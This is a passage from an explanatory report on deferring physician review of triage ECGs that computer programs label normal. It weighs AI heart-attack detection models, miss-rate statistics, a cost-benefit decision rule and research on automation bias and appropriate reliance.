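Researchers have since run such models on large groups of emergency patients, most of whom were not having a heart attack. Lindow and colleagues applied Queen of Hearts to the first emergency department ECG of 24,511 consecutive patients with chest pain, recorded in 2017 and 2018. It detected 243 of the 467 OMIs, or 52%, far below the 81% on the blog's cases. It still detected many more than STEMI criteria applied by computer (23%) or the heart attack statements of a rule-based program from Glasgow (32%).

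The model flagged 480 patients, and about half of them had an OMI. That is accurate enough to make an alarm well worth answering, even if the physician has to leave another patient.

A department that wants to defer tracings cares more about the patients the model does not flag. Of these 24,031 patients, 224 had an OMI, or about one in 107. The rate among all patients was one in 52, so the absence of an alarm only halved the risk. Even at the lowest alarm threshold the researchers report, the model flagged 1,118 patients and missed 167 OMIs, about one in 140 of the unflagged patients.

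That doesn't mean one in 140 computer-normal tracings would hide a blocked artery, because many of the unflagged tracings were surely abnormal in other ways and would have gone to a physician under deferral. Lindow and colleagues do not report how many of the missed patients had tracings that the Glasgow program labeled "normal". They do print one example of the kind of case that worries critics, a 68-year-old woman with an OMI whose tracing the Glasgow program described as an early repolarization pattern, usually a harmless variant. The model flagged it with a score of 0.93 out of 1.

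The patients were also harder to diagnose than average, because ambulance crews had already taken many with an obvious STEMI elsewhere. That probably explains part of the drop from earlier tests. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a review of such models, gives a sensitivity of 81% for the same family of software in a group where more than one patient in five had an OMI, compared with one in 52 in Sweden. Smith, Meyers and Herman also co-wrote the Swedish study, but physicians decided which patients had an OMI before anyone ran the model, and the company ran it without knowing their decisions.

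Patients with an OMI that the model did not flag waited a median of 19 hours after the ECG for angiography, compared with 2.8 hours for those it flagged. No physician saw the model's output, so the difference reflects ordinary care. Physicians were already slow to find the blockage when the ECG showed little, and it is hard to see how much longer they would have taken if they had first looked at the ECG an hour later.

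Another model, AiTiA MI, has a setting intended for clearing patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the first emergency department ECG of 12,630 patients with a suspected heart attack in two European cohorts. The model cleared patients if it estimated their probability of a heart attack at below 2%. It cleared 14% of patients in one cohort and 19% in the other, about 2,140 in all.

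Of those, 57 had a heart attack, but only four had an OMI. Most of the 57 had a type 2 heart attack, in which there is no fresh clot in an artery but the heart needs more oxygen than it receives, for example because it is beating very fast. Women made up 36% of the patients but 32 of the 57 misses (56%), a difference that needs checking in a larger group. The researchers may have slightly undercounted OMIs because they left out heart attack patients who had no angiogram.

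Four missed OMIs among some 2,140 cleared patients is a good result in a population where about 6% had one. But the model achieved this by clearing few people. Rule-based programs labeled 26% to 51% of tracings normal in the triage studies, so deferring only the tracings AiTiA MI cleared might spare physicians fewer interruptions than deferring all those the older programs call normal. The model could clear a larger share at an ordinary triage desk, where patients are younger and less likely to be having a heart attack. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the model, see it as an addition to troponin testing, which was clearly more accurate in both cohorts.

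Software that catches more heart attacks can also raise more false alarms. In the Busan study by Choi and colleagues, the neural-network software detected more STEMIs than the physicians (97% against 68%) but correctly ruled out STEMI in fewer of the other tracings (76% against 84%). Used as a triage filter, it would send the physician some unnecessary alerts.

Other recent results are less relevant to deferral because the patients were already suspected of having a heart attack. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes an American registry of 1,032 patients in which the Queen of Hearts model would have raised the detection of true emergencies from 71% to 92% and cut false alarms from 42% to 8%. But all of these patients had already triggered an emergency call, and the researchers applied the model afterwards. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered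 ECG Model* likewise tested the model on patients whom physicians already suspected of having an OMI.

A few trials have used such software during care. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* describes a randomized trial in which neural-network software helped emergency staff reopen the arteries of STEMI patients sooner. According to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, a larger trial in Turkey, DIFOCCULT-3, planned to enroll 6,000 patients at 18 hospitals and measure deaths and readmissions after a year, with results due in 2026. These trials test whether an alarm speeds up treatment. A trial of deferral would have to track the outcomes of patients without an alarm to test whether they can safely wait.

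### When the first tracing really is normal

The first ECG may show no sign of a heart attack for either a physician or a computer to find, because an artery can close after the recording, or close and reopen several times. Champetier and colleagues note that some of their patients had ST elevation in the ambulance that disappeared before they reached the hospital.

In *Diagnostic time course, treatment, and in-hospital outcomes*, Riley, Newby and colleagues (2013) used an American registry of 41,560 STEMI patients from 2007 to 2010 to measure how often a STEMI appears only on a later ECG. The first ECG was nondiagnostic in 4,566 patients (11%), who were diagnosed from a later one. For 3,305 of them (72.4%), the diagnostic ECG came within 90 minutes of the first. The American *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2025) cites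 these figures in support of repeating the ECG when the first one is nondiagnostic, especially if the pain continues or the patient gets worse.

"Nondiagnostic" is much broader than "normal". It includes tracings with obvious abnormalities that do not meet the criteria for STEMI, many of which would still go straight to a physician under deferral. The 11% is therefore not the share of STEMIs that start with a computer-normal ECG.

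Riley and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or in recommended treatment between patients diagnosed on the first ECG and those diagnosed later. This is only weak support for deferral, because everyone in the second group had a repeat ECG that revealed the STEMI. A patient who never had a repeat ECG, or had it too late to show the change, would not appear in the group. The result suggests that patients do well when staff keep checking, but deferral might make staff check less.

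The man in the earlier example arrives at 2:00 with chest pain, has an ECG at 2:06 and sees a physician at 4:00. If his STEMI develops later and follows the registry's timing, there is nearly a three-in-four chance that a repeat ECG would show it by 3:36. Under deferral, no physician will have looked at his first ECG by then, so none will have had a reason to order a second.

Immediate review doesn't guarantee a second ECG either. A physician who looks at a truly normal ECG for a few seconds, without meeting the patient, may simply sign it and hand it back. These patients need a repeat ECG while the pain lasts, and nurses could record one on a fixed schedule without asking a physician. A department that adopted this schedule along with deferral might well find more late STEMIs than it does now.

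The repeat tracing can also get the wrong label. The first of McLaren's four patients had a second ECG an hour after the first. The ST segments at the front of the chest had straightened further, but the computer and the cardiologist both read it as normal again. Continuing symptoms and a troponin of 611 ng/L led staff to call the catheterization team, who found the artery completely blocked. In the study by Smith and colleagues, five patients had an abnormal label on the first ECG (STEMI in two of them) and a normal label on a later tracing that still showed an OMI. If a department filed each new tracing by its own label, it would set aside the second one without anyone comparing it with the first.

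## How many missed heart attacks the figures allow

Deutsch and colleagues found no STEMIs among 2,275 patients, while the figure in McLaren's Code STEMI series was 4.1%. Both results could come from the same hospital in the same year. Explaining how requires knowing how common STEMI is among people who have a triage ECG.

Suppose 0.5% of triage ECGs come from patients with a STEMI, a round number chosen for illustration. Villarroel and colleagues found that the computer gave 45% of triage ECGs one of the two normal labels. At that rate, a department would have to record about 5,060 triage ECGs to collect 2,275 computer-normal ones. About 25 of the 5,060 would come from patients with a STEMI, and the computer would label 4.1% of those 25, or about one, normal. Deutsch and colleagues should therefore have expected about one missed STEMI, and would have had about a 35% chance of finding none.

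A department would have to record about 79,000 triage ECGs to see 394 STEMIs, the number in McLaren's series, and the computer would read about 35,000 of those ECGs as normal. That is roughly 15 times as many computer-normal ECGs as in the Baystate cohort, although the 35,000 is an estimate because nobody counted them. Sixteen misses in 35,000 is about 1 in 2,200. At that rate, the expected number of missed STEMIs in the Quebec cohort of 1,051 is about 0.5, so the one disputed STEMI there is also unsurprising.

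### Why a high NPV is easy to get

Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, a letter about shoulder examinations, write out how NPV depends on three other quantities:

NPV = specificity × (1 − prevalence) / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test clears, which here means the share of patients without a STEMI whose tracing the program labels normal. The top line is the share of all patients whom the program clears correctly, and the bottom line adds those it clears by mistake. With 200,000 triage ECGs and the figures above, the numbers are:

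| | STEMI | No STEMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeled normal** | 41 | 89,959 | 90,000 |
| **Any other label** | 959 | 109,041 | 110,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

The NPV is 89,959 out of 90,000, or 99.95%. Specificity is only 45% because many people without a STEMI have another abnormality on their ECG, but that hardly affects the NPV.

A weighted coin that came up "normal" 45% of the time, used in place of the program, would label 450 of the 1,000 STEMIs normal, along with 89,550 of the other tracings, for an NPV of 99.5%. Changing the weighting would not change the NPV, because a random label's specificity equals one minus its sensitivity, which reduces the NPV formula to one minus the prevalence. Even a program that labeled 90,000 tracings normal, including all 1,000 STEMIs, would have an NPV of 98.9%.

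The program's performance can therefore move the NPV only between 98.9% and 100%, a range too narrow for the way researchers planned and reported the cohorts. Deutsch and colleagues chose their sample size to estimate predictive values to within two percentage points, a margin wider than the whole range. In the North Carolina study by Hughes and colleagues, the confidence interval for the NPV started at 97%, according to REBEL EM. If the computer had labeled all five of that study's STEMIs normal, they would have been 5 of 222 normal readings, and the NPV for STEMI would still have been 97.7%.

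*Performance of Emergency Department Screening Criteria for an Early ECG* (Yiadom, Baugh and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example of the same effect. Yiadom and colleagues studied the rules seven American emergency departments used to decide who gets an ECG on arrival. A miss was a patient with a STEMI who did not have an ECG within 15 minutes. One department missed 14 of its 43 STEMIs and another missed 2 of 59, yet both had an NPV of 99.99%. The researchers reported NPV only for completeness, because they did not expect it to separate good screening from bad when STEMI is so rare.

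Baeyens and colleagues advise against applying an NPV from one setting to another with a different prevalence, and suggest using likelihood ratios instead. The negative likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which here is 0.041 / 0.452, or 0.09. A normal label therefore cuts the odds of a STEMI about elevenfold, while a label assigned by coin toss leaves them unchanged. As a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence against a disease, and the program's ratio is just under that threshold. The ratio varies less between settings than an NPV does, but it will be worse in a department whose patients have subtler heart attacks.

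### Other values for the prevalence

The 0.5% is a reasonable guess, but departments differ a great deal. The charges reported in *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram* imply one STEMI per 434 triage ECGs in Detroit, or 0.23%. Yiadom and colleagues counted 355 STEMIs among 51,815 early ECGs, or 0.69%, and their seven departments ranged from 0.29% to 5.06%. Keeping the other two figures fixed gives:

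| STEMIs among triage ECGs | Computer-normal readings per missed STEMI | Misses expected in 2,275 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 4,800 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.29% | 3,800 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 2,200 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.69% | 1,600 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 1.22% | 900 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 5.06% | 220 | 10.5 | below 0.01% |

The bottom row is unrealistic. The department with 5.06% got that figure by recording early ECGs from only 3% of its visitors, and surely fewer than 45% of the ECGs in such a narrowly chosen group would be normal. The Baystate result and the 4.1% are compatible in the other rows, though only barely at 1.22%.

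The 4.1% is also uncertain. Its range is 2.5% to 6.5%, which at a prevalence of 0.5% means between one missed STEMI in 3,600 computer-normal readings and one in 1,400.

Even the count of STEMIs is uncertain. In *Door-to-Balloon Time Outperforms ST-Segment Elevation*, 60 of 410 heart attacks had a final diagnosis of STEMI although the ECG did not meet the criteria, and 15 that met the criteria had a final diagnosis of non-STEMI. A department that estimated STEMI prevalence from discharge diagnoses could easily be off by a tenth or more.

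Critics care more about OMI, which is probably both more common and more often labeled normal. Suppose, pessimistically, that 1% of triage patients have an OMI and the computer labels 8% of those normal. Then about one in 560 computer-normal readings would come from a patient with an OMI, and a cohort of 2,275 such readings should include about four. The chance of finding none would be under 2%. Deutsch and colleagues found no ACS of any kind, so their result is evidence against a rate that high, at least for patients like those at Baystate.

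### What finding none can exclude

If the true miss rate is π, the chance that n patients include no miss is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest rate that the data leave open is the one at which this chance falls to some small value α. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, solve for it:

π = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 2,275 patients and α = 0.025, the level Deutsch and colleagues used, π is 0.00162, or about 1 in 600, which gives an NPV of 99.84%. The published limit is 99.6%, which corresponds to a miss rate of 1 in 250. At that true rate, the cohort would have included nine missed STEMIs on average, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 9,000.

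A quicker version is the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at 3/n for α = 0.05, or about 1 in 760 here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule but adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for events. The formula assumes that they would have noticed every one. If the chart review at Baystate would have caught only 80% of missed STEMIs, the limit moves from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 500. No formula corrects for eligible patients who never entered the cohort.

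Deutsch and colleagues write that the safety of deferral depends on the lower confidence limit for sensitivity, which they could not calculate. Assuming a prevalence allows a rough estimate. If 0.5% of triage patients have a STEMI and the computer reads 45% of tracings as normal, a miss rate of 1 in 600 computer-normal tracings means that the program labels about 15% of STEMIs normal. The Baystate cohort alone is therefore compatible with a sensitivity as low as 85%, or 68% at Detroit's prevalence. McLaren's series, despite its faults, is much more informative about this lower limit.

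Smaller studies can't rule out high rates of missed heart attacks. Stanley and colleagues did not check whether any of their 153 patients with a computer-normal ECG had a heart attack. Even if none did, the upper limit on the rate would be 1 in 42. Studies with few heart attacks also measure sensitivity imprecisely. In *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* (2026), software called MEDI-AI detected 10 of 11 STEMIs, but the upper limit on the share it misses was 41%.

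An interval's upper limit marks the worst case that the data leave open, not a likely one. Stephen Smith wrote on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog that the North Carolina interval leaves "a good chance" that a computer-normal reading misses 3% of significant abnormalities. The 3% is a share of normal readings, not of abnormalities. The chance is also not good, because if 3% of computer-normal tracings had a significant finding, a sample of 222 would contain one or none only about 1% of the time.

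### A year in one department

At 14.6 triage ECGs a day, a department records about 5,330 a year, of which some 2,390 are "normal" or "otherwise normal". The expected number of missed STEMIs depends on which rate one applies:

- **About 1 in 2,200**, from the reconciliation above: one a year.
- **About 1 in 600**, the exact limit for the Baystate cohort: just under four a year.
- **1 in 250**, the published limit: between nine and ten a year.

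Only the first figure is an estimate; the other two are upper limits, which depend as much on the size of the study as on the software. If the department deferred only tracings labeled "normal", it would defer fewer, about 1,800 a year. Deutsch and colleagues studied only 1,170 such tracings, so the upper limit for that group is about 1 miss in 320, or between five and six a year. This more cautious policy has a higher limit only because there is less evidence about it.

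The number of missed STEMIs in a year can also be estimated without the ceilings, by multiplying the number of STEMIs seen at triage by the share the program labels normal. For Detroit's 50 STEMIs a year, a share of 4.1% means about two misses, if all 50 patients came through triage. The exact Baystate limit would allow 16 misses, or 32%, but McLaren's data all but rule out a share that high.

Deferral would delay only those cases missed by the computer that a physician would have recognized. If physicians recognize 6 in 16 of them, as in McLaren's series, deferral at a department with one missed STEMI a year would delay one recognizable case about every two and a half years. Physicians would have to read nearly 6,000 computer-normal tracings to find one such case, which would take about 49 hours at 30 seconds each. With only 16 patients in the series, though, the share recognized could be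 anywhere from 15% to 65%.

In the Quebec study, Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues recorded a relevant change in management for 0.29% of patients with a "normal" label. For 1,800 such tracings a year, that rate gives about five changes, and the confidence interval of 0.1% to 0.8% gives a range of 2 to 14. Not all five would be missed heart attacks. At the Quebec rates, they would include three or four emergency referrals for catheterization and one or two patients with a final diagnosis of STEMI. Deferral would not necessarily delay all of those referrals, since a positive troponin can also prompt one, as it did for the 68-year-old woman McLaren discusses.

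### How large a study would have to be

Suppose a department would accept deferral if researchers could exclude a miss rate of 1 in 2,000. Rearranging Carter and Woolson's formula gives the sample size:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − π)

With α = 0.025 and π = 1/2,000, that comes to about 7,400 computer-normal tracings with no misses, or three years' worth at Baystate's volume. The rule of three gives 6,000.

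Those figures are too optimistic, because they hold only if the study finds no missed STEMIs. If the true rate is 1 in 2,200, a sample of 7,400 will include three or four on average and has only a 3% chance of including none. Researchers would need nearly two million tracings to have an 80% chance of showing that a rate of 1 in 2,200 is below 1 in 2,000. If the true rate is 1 in 4,000, they would need about 50,000. Collecting that many would take Baystate 21 years, or ten such departments two years.

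Starting from heart attacks takes much less work. At a STEMI prevalence of 0.5%, a department will see about 560 STEMIs in the time it takes to record 50,000 computer-normal tracings. Checking how the computer labeled those 560 patients' first ECGs gives nearly the same information as following all 50,000 people, provided the department also counts its triage ECGs and records the share the computer calls normal. Both figures are easy to get from the machines.

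By this method, some departments may already be able to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 2,000. Where only 0.29% of triage patients have a STEMI, the program would have to label 7.8% of STEMIs normal to reach that rate, and the upper end of McLaren's interval is 6.5%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the threshold drops to 4.5%, which is too close to the observed 4.1% to rule out that rate. Neither comparison includes the blocked arteries that hospitals treated late as non-STEMIs, so a new series would have to start with every patient who had an OMI, whatever the final diagnosis.

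## Whether waiting is sound reliance or automation bias

However large the studies get, a department that defers review of tracings the computer reads as normal will eventually leave someone with a blocked artery in the waiting room because of that reading. Many people would call that automation bias, which means following a machine's output in place of the checking or judgment the situation calls for. Whether they would be right depends on how much checking the situation called for, which a single bad outcome can't settle.

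### What makes reliance appropriate

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe two mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on a machine where it isn't good enough. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did this when they failed to step in after their navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting a machine that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers. Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. An emergency physician can distrust the ECG program and still go by its label because three ambulances have just arrived.

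Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for their attention. Work in an emergency department largely fits this description.

It is hard to know how much checking is enough. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that an observer can call an operator complacent only after comparing what the operator did with the best possible way of dividing attention. Someone watching ten instruments can't look at them all at once, so even a perfect schedule of glances will miss some signals. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of poor design.

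*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency* applies the idea to a flight simulator by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best schedule in that model was the same however reliable the automation was. That result can't apply to ECGs, where the value of a check depends directly on how often it finds something.

A missed error doesn't prove bias, because even a well-chosen checking rule misses some. Hospitals don't send everyone with chest pain for an angiogram, so they miss some blocked arteries that an angiogram would have shown. Nobody calls that bias, since angiograms carry risks and no hospital could do that many.

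The usual definition in research on AI advice leaves no room for this. It treats reliance as appropriate if people follow the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which would make every deferred heart attack a case of over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this confuses two things: whether people have an accurate idea of how often the machine is right, and whether they choose sensibly given what they can see. They propose a comparison with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and picks whatever gives the best expected result. The *reliance level* is the probability of following the machine when its recommendation differs from the person's own:

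γ = Pr(follow the machine | machine and person disagree)

People over-rely on the machine if they follow it more often than a rational decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often. Even a rational decision-maker will make some errors by following the machine.

Guo and colleagues also divide the loss from bad decisions into two parts. Let R be the rational decision-maker's expected score, B the score people actually achieve, and Rₘ the best score available to someone who follows the machine as often as they do. R − Rₘ is the loss from relying on the machine too much or too little, and Rₘ − B is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. A department could defer a sensible number of tracings and still lose a good deal by deferring the wrong ones, for example by treating a 65-year-old with crushing chest pain the same as a 25-year-old with palpitations.

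Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance or over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three scoring methods. The methods differ on cases where the person and the machine are both wrong, as when a physician looks at a tracing the computer read as normal and also misses the blockage. The traditional method, which ten of the studies used, scores these cases as over-reliance. Another ten used a method that excludes them because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the machine when the two agree. In McLaren's series, emergency physicians failed to recognize the problem in ten of 16 patients. If a physician looked at each of those ten tracings, the traditional method would score all ten as over-reliance, while the other would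 exclude them.

The experiments are of limited help with triage. In 20 of the 22, participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas deferral means that no physician gives an answer at triage. Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22, often working on tasks in which they had no particular stake.

### The argument for deferral in these terms

The main papers in favor of deferral don't discuss automation bias or appropriate reliance, but they contain most of the material for an argument about them. The argument below is reconstructed from those papers.

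Deferral as Hughes and colleagues propose it relies only on the "normal" label. Lee and See call this high functional specificity, meaning that people trust each function of a machine according to how well that function works. This specificity matters because the programs do other things much less well. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 ambulance ECGs in which the software recognized only 58 of 100 STEMIs. But the most common labels on those it missed were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed", and under deferral a technician would take ECGs with either label to a physician. A department can therefore rely on the word "normal" without treating the absence of the word "STEMI" as reassuring.

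Researchers have also measured how often the "normal" label is wrong, and Holmes and colleagues base their argument on the large cohort studies that did so. A physician will still read the tracing later and may catch a wrong label. Finally, checking takes time that Deutsch and colleagues think staff could spend on direct patient care, and Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues say the interruptions lower the quality of care and raise the risk of error.

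If all of this holds, deferring review of a computer-normal tracing is sound reliance even when the reading turns out to be wrong. The strongest part of the argument is that physicians defer only the tracings the computer labels normal. The error rate is known only roughly, and a later reading can't help a patient whose heart stops in the waiting room. The weakest part is the claimed burden of immediate review, since studies offer little evidence that ECG interruptions harm anyone.

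### A rule for deciding, with an example

The argument implies a rule. A department should defer a tracing if

p × H < C

where p is the chance that the tracing hides an emergency a physician would have spotted, H is the harm done by the delay, and C is the cost of showing the tracing to a physician at once. The cost includes any harm to the patients whose care the physician breaks off.

For H, the American guideline by Rao and colleagues links each 30-minute delay in treating a STEMI to a 7.5% higher relative risk of dying within a year. If 10% of patients would die without the delay, a 7.5% relative increase would raise that to 10.75%, not 17.5%. The figure is an association and may overstate the harm of delay, because patients treated late may have been older or had more confusing symptoms. But heart muscle dies fastest in the first hours, so an early delay could do more harm than an average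 one.

Take the man from the first example, who waits 110 minutes longer for a physician to read his tracing. The calculation needs these assumptions:

- One in 2,200 computer-normal tracings comes from a patient with a STEMI, the central estimate from the previous section.
- Physicians would recognize 6 in 16 of those at a glance, as in McLaren's series.
- Treatment starts 110 minutes later, the same as the delay in reading.
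- With prompt treatment, 10% of these patients would die within a year.

The first two give a p of about 1 in 5,900. Over 110 minutes, the risk of death is multiplied by 1.075^(110/30), or 1.30, so mortality rises from 10% to about 13%, and H is 0.03 deaths. Multiplying p by H gives one extra death for every 193,000 deferred tracings. At a department like Baystate, with about 2,390 "normal" or "otherwise normal" tracings a year, that would be one such death every 80 years.

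That alone does not justify deferral, because C is small too. At the 2.8 minutes per tracing that Villarroel and colleagues measured, technicians would spend about 9,000 hours carrying 193,000 tracings to a physician, and physicians would spend about 1,600 hours reading them at 30 seconds each. At the assistant's wage used earlier and $200 an hour for the physician, avoiding one death would cost a little under $600,000. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. If staff time were the only cost, immediate review would be well worth the money, and Smith's preference for being bothered would be rational rather than a case of disuse.

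The decision therefore depends on how much interruptions harm other patients. In Los Angeles, 48% of ECG readings interrupted another task, and at that rate deferring 193,000 tracings would spare physicians about 93,000 interruptions. Counting deaths alone, deferral would save lives overall if more than one in 93,000 ECG interruptions causes a death. No study of interruptions comes close to being able to detect a rate that low, and the true rate might be that high or ten times lower.

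Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a good deal:

| Change to the example | Deferred tracings per extra death | Interruptions avoided per extra death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 193,000 | 93,000 |
| Four-hour delay | 75,000 | 36,000 |
| 30-minute delay | 780,000 | 375,000 |
| Physicians would recognize every missed case | 72,000 | 35,000 |
| One missed STEMI in 600, the exact Baystate limit | 53,000 | 25,000 |
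| One missed OMI in 560, the pessimistic estimate | 49,000 | 24,000 |

The calculation leaves out patients who survive with a weakened heart and those who have a sudden cardiac arrest, whose risk doesn't build gradually with each half hour of waiting and which is much more survivable when the patient is on a monitor. Both omissions favor deferral. A fuller calculation would also count the non-fatal errors that interruptions cause. Counting them would favor deferral, but less clearly than its supporters assume, because the errors in the Sydney study were mostly procedural.

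### An uncertain error rate, and errors that physicians share

Deutsch and colleagues suggest judging deferral by the lower confidence limit for sensitivity, which means planning for the worst rate the data allow. The decision rule doesn't require this. If each missed heart attack does the same harm, only the expected number of misses matters, and the worst case counts in proportion to its probability. A hospital still has a good reason to lean toward caution, because wrongly skipping reviews may harm patients before anyone notices, while keeping unnecessary reviews takes some minutes.

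The hospital's own error rate may also differ from the published one because of its patients or its machine's settings. Relying on a measured error rate is sound only if it was measured on a similar machine and similar patients.

The programs also tend to miss blockages with subtle signs, a pattern that average error rates hide. An editor's note accompanying the review by DiFabio and Patel adds two rarer patterns, de Winter and Aslanger, to the signs already described. A department can't set these tracings aside for special treatment, because the "normal" label doesn't distinguish them from the others.

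The objection is weaker because physicians tend to miss the same patterns as the program, and a second reader who makes the same mistakes as the first adds little. Perrichot and colleagues describe the agreement between emergency physicians and experts on major abnormalities as only moderate. Deferral therefore suits departments whose physicians read ECGs poorly. If a department trained its physicians to spot every blockage the program misses, deferral would cause nearly three times as many deaths there as in the example. Smith and his colleagues presumably read ECGs much better than average, so their reluctance to skip a tracing may be right for them but a poor guide for other hospitals.

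### Limiting which tracings wait, and for how long

Patients with chest pain are more likely to be having a heart attack than other triage patients, and this remains true when the computer labels their ECG normal. Suppose that 0.8% of triage patients with chest pain have a STEMI, against 0.1% of the others. If 58% of patients have chest pain, as in the Baystate cohort, the overall rate is about 0.5%. A normal label cuts the odds of STEMI roughly elevenfold in both groups, to about 1 in 1,400 for patients with chest pain and 1 in 11,000 for those without. A department that deferred review only for patients without chest pain would get 42% of the saving from deferring both groups, with about 8% of the risk.

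This is the kind of gain Guo and colleagues mean when they distinguish relying too much from relying in the wrong cases. But the two prevalences are made up, and the label may not work equally well in both groups. Patients without chest pain can also have other dangerous conditions, and the Derby physicians wanted action on three in ten of their tracings.

Age is a less reliable limit on deferral than it seems. A comment published with DiFabio and Patel's review suggests deferral for low-risk patients, such as those under 35, but the man whose case Dr. Smith's ECG Blog uses to argue against deferral was 30. A rule based on symptoms, unlike one based on age alone, would have sent his ECG to a physician without delay.

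Waiting times vary far more than the single figure of 110 minutes suggests, and a cap on the wait would address this. If a physician had to read every deferred tracing within 30 minutes, the expected harm would be a quarter of that in the example and less than a tenth of that for a four-hour wait.

A cap on the wait gives up the saving in staff time, but the example suggests that this saving was small anyway. The cap could still prevent most interruptions. Baystate's computer-normal tracings arrive on average once every three and a half hours, so a technician would usually have half an hour to catch a physician between tasks. On a bad evening there might be no such moment, and the technician would have to interrupt. Holding the tracing for a short time still seems better than letting it wait for the patient's turn.

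### Whether the later reading is a real check

The physician who eventually sees the patient will find a tracing marked "normal" that nobody considered urgent. In an experiment, deliberately incorrect computer readings made readers substantially less accurate, so the physician could repeat the program's mistake. That would weaken the argument for deferral, which depends on the later review being a second chance to find an error.

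A physician who glances at the tracing immediately also sees the computer's "normal" label, and knows less about the patient. By the later reading, the physician has a history, and perhaps a troponin result, to weigh against the label. The main drawback of deferral is that physicians read the tracing once instead of twice.

A department could print the computer's interpretation on a separate sheet, or have physicians write down their own reading before seeing the computer's. Raees and Papangelis found that measures that make people think before accepting advice, known as cognitive forcing, tended to improve reliance. Explaining the machine's answer with examples, or showing how uncertain it was, made no difference. Most of the participants were laypeople, so the result is only a reason to try the idea with physicians.

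Random audits can detect a large rise in the miss rate but are poor at tracking the ordinary rate. If a physician re-read 100 randomly chosen deferred tracings each month, a miss rate of 1 in 2,200 would put about one missed STEMI in the sample every two years, too few for monitoring. If someone changed a setting and the rate rose to 1 in 100, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one miss within a month and a 95% chance within three months. The auditor would have to recognize the miss, preferably with the computer's reading hidden. Starting from proven heart attacks is still the better way to measure the ordinary rate.

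### A policy and a habit

An emergency department can defer review without automation bias if it has written down which computer label counts, on which machine, for which patients and for how long, and someone checks the results. A hospital that requires immediate review still has automation bias if a busy physician has come to assume that "normal" is always correct and signs the tracing without really looking at it.

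In a 2012 paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones suggests dropping the word "complacency" and asking instead whether someone failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. That distinction helps to separate sound reliance from automation bias. A department that has estimated its miss rate and decided to live with it has accepted a risk. Its decision may be wrong, but showing that means disputing its figures. A physician who signs without looking has probably stopped perceiving any risk.

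Experience makes this worse. Aerossurance describes a 2015 railway incident near Doncaster in which track workers walked back along a line that was still open to trains. They assumed this would be fine after lunch because they had done it earlier without trouble. Physicians can come to trust a "normal" ECG label in the same way, over a much longer period. If a department sees one recognizable missed STEMI every two and a half years and ten physicians share the work, each will meet one about every 25 years. A physician could go through most of a career without seeing a "normal" label miss a STEMI, so personal experience is almost useless for judging how far to trust the label.

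Unexamined trust also spreads easily to less reliable outputs. A physician who has come to rely on "normal" may start to feel reassured whenever the computer doesn't print "STEMI", but in the ambulance study it failed to print that label for 42 of the 100 STEMIs. A written policy can prevent this mistake by naming the one label that allows review to wait.

A department can have a deferral policy and still rely on the computer unsoundly. Managers who adopt deferral because the waiting room is full, without finding out how their machines are set or what happened to the patients, trust the label much as the hurried physician does, but their decision affects everyone who walks in. If a patient then dies in the waiting room, Moray and Inagaki's warning applies. An inquiry that called the technician complacent would misplace the blame, because the technician who filed the electrocardiogram did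 what the department asked.

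## Professional guidance and hospital policies

National guidance mostly rules out having technicians file computer-normal ECGs for patients who might be having a heart attack, because American, European and Australian guidance all call for someone to interpret the ECG within ten minutes. The guidance is looser for other patients, which has allowed at least one Scottish department to let those patients' computer-normal ECGs wait.

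### The ten-minute limit

The 2025 ACS guideline by Rao and colleagues, backed by the main American cardiology and emergency medicine societies, sets separate ten-minute limits for ambulance crews and hospitals. For ambulance crews, the ten minutes start when a professional who can record and read an ECG first assesses the patient, while in hospital they start when the patient arrives. Both recommendations are class 1, the strongest grade, and rest on moderate-quality evidence from nonrandomized studies (level B-NR). The hospital recommendation is adapted from a 2021 American guideline on chest pain.

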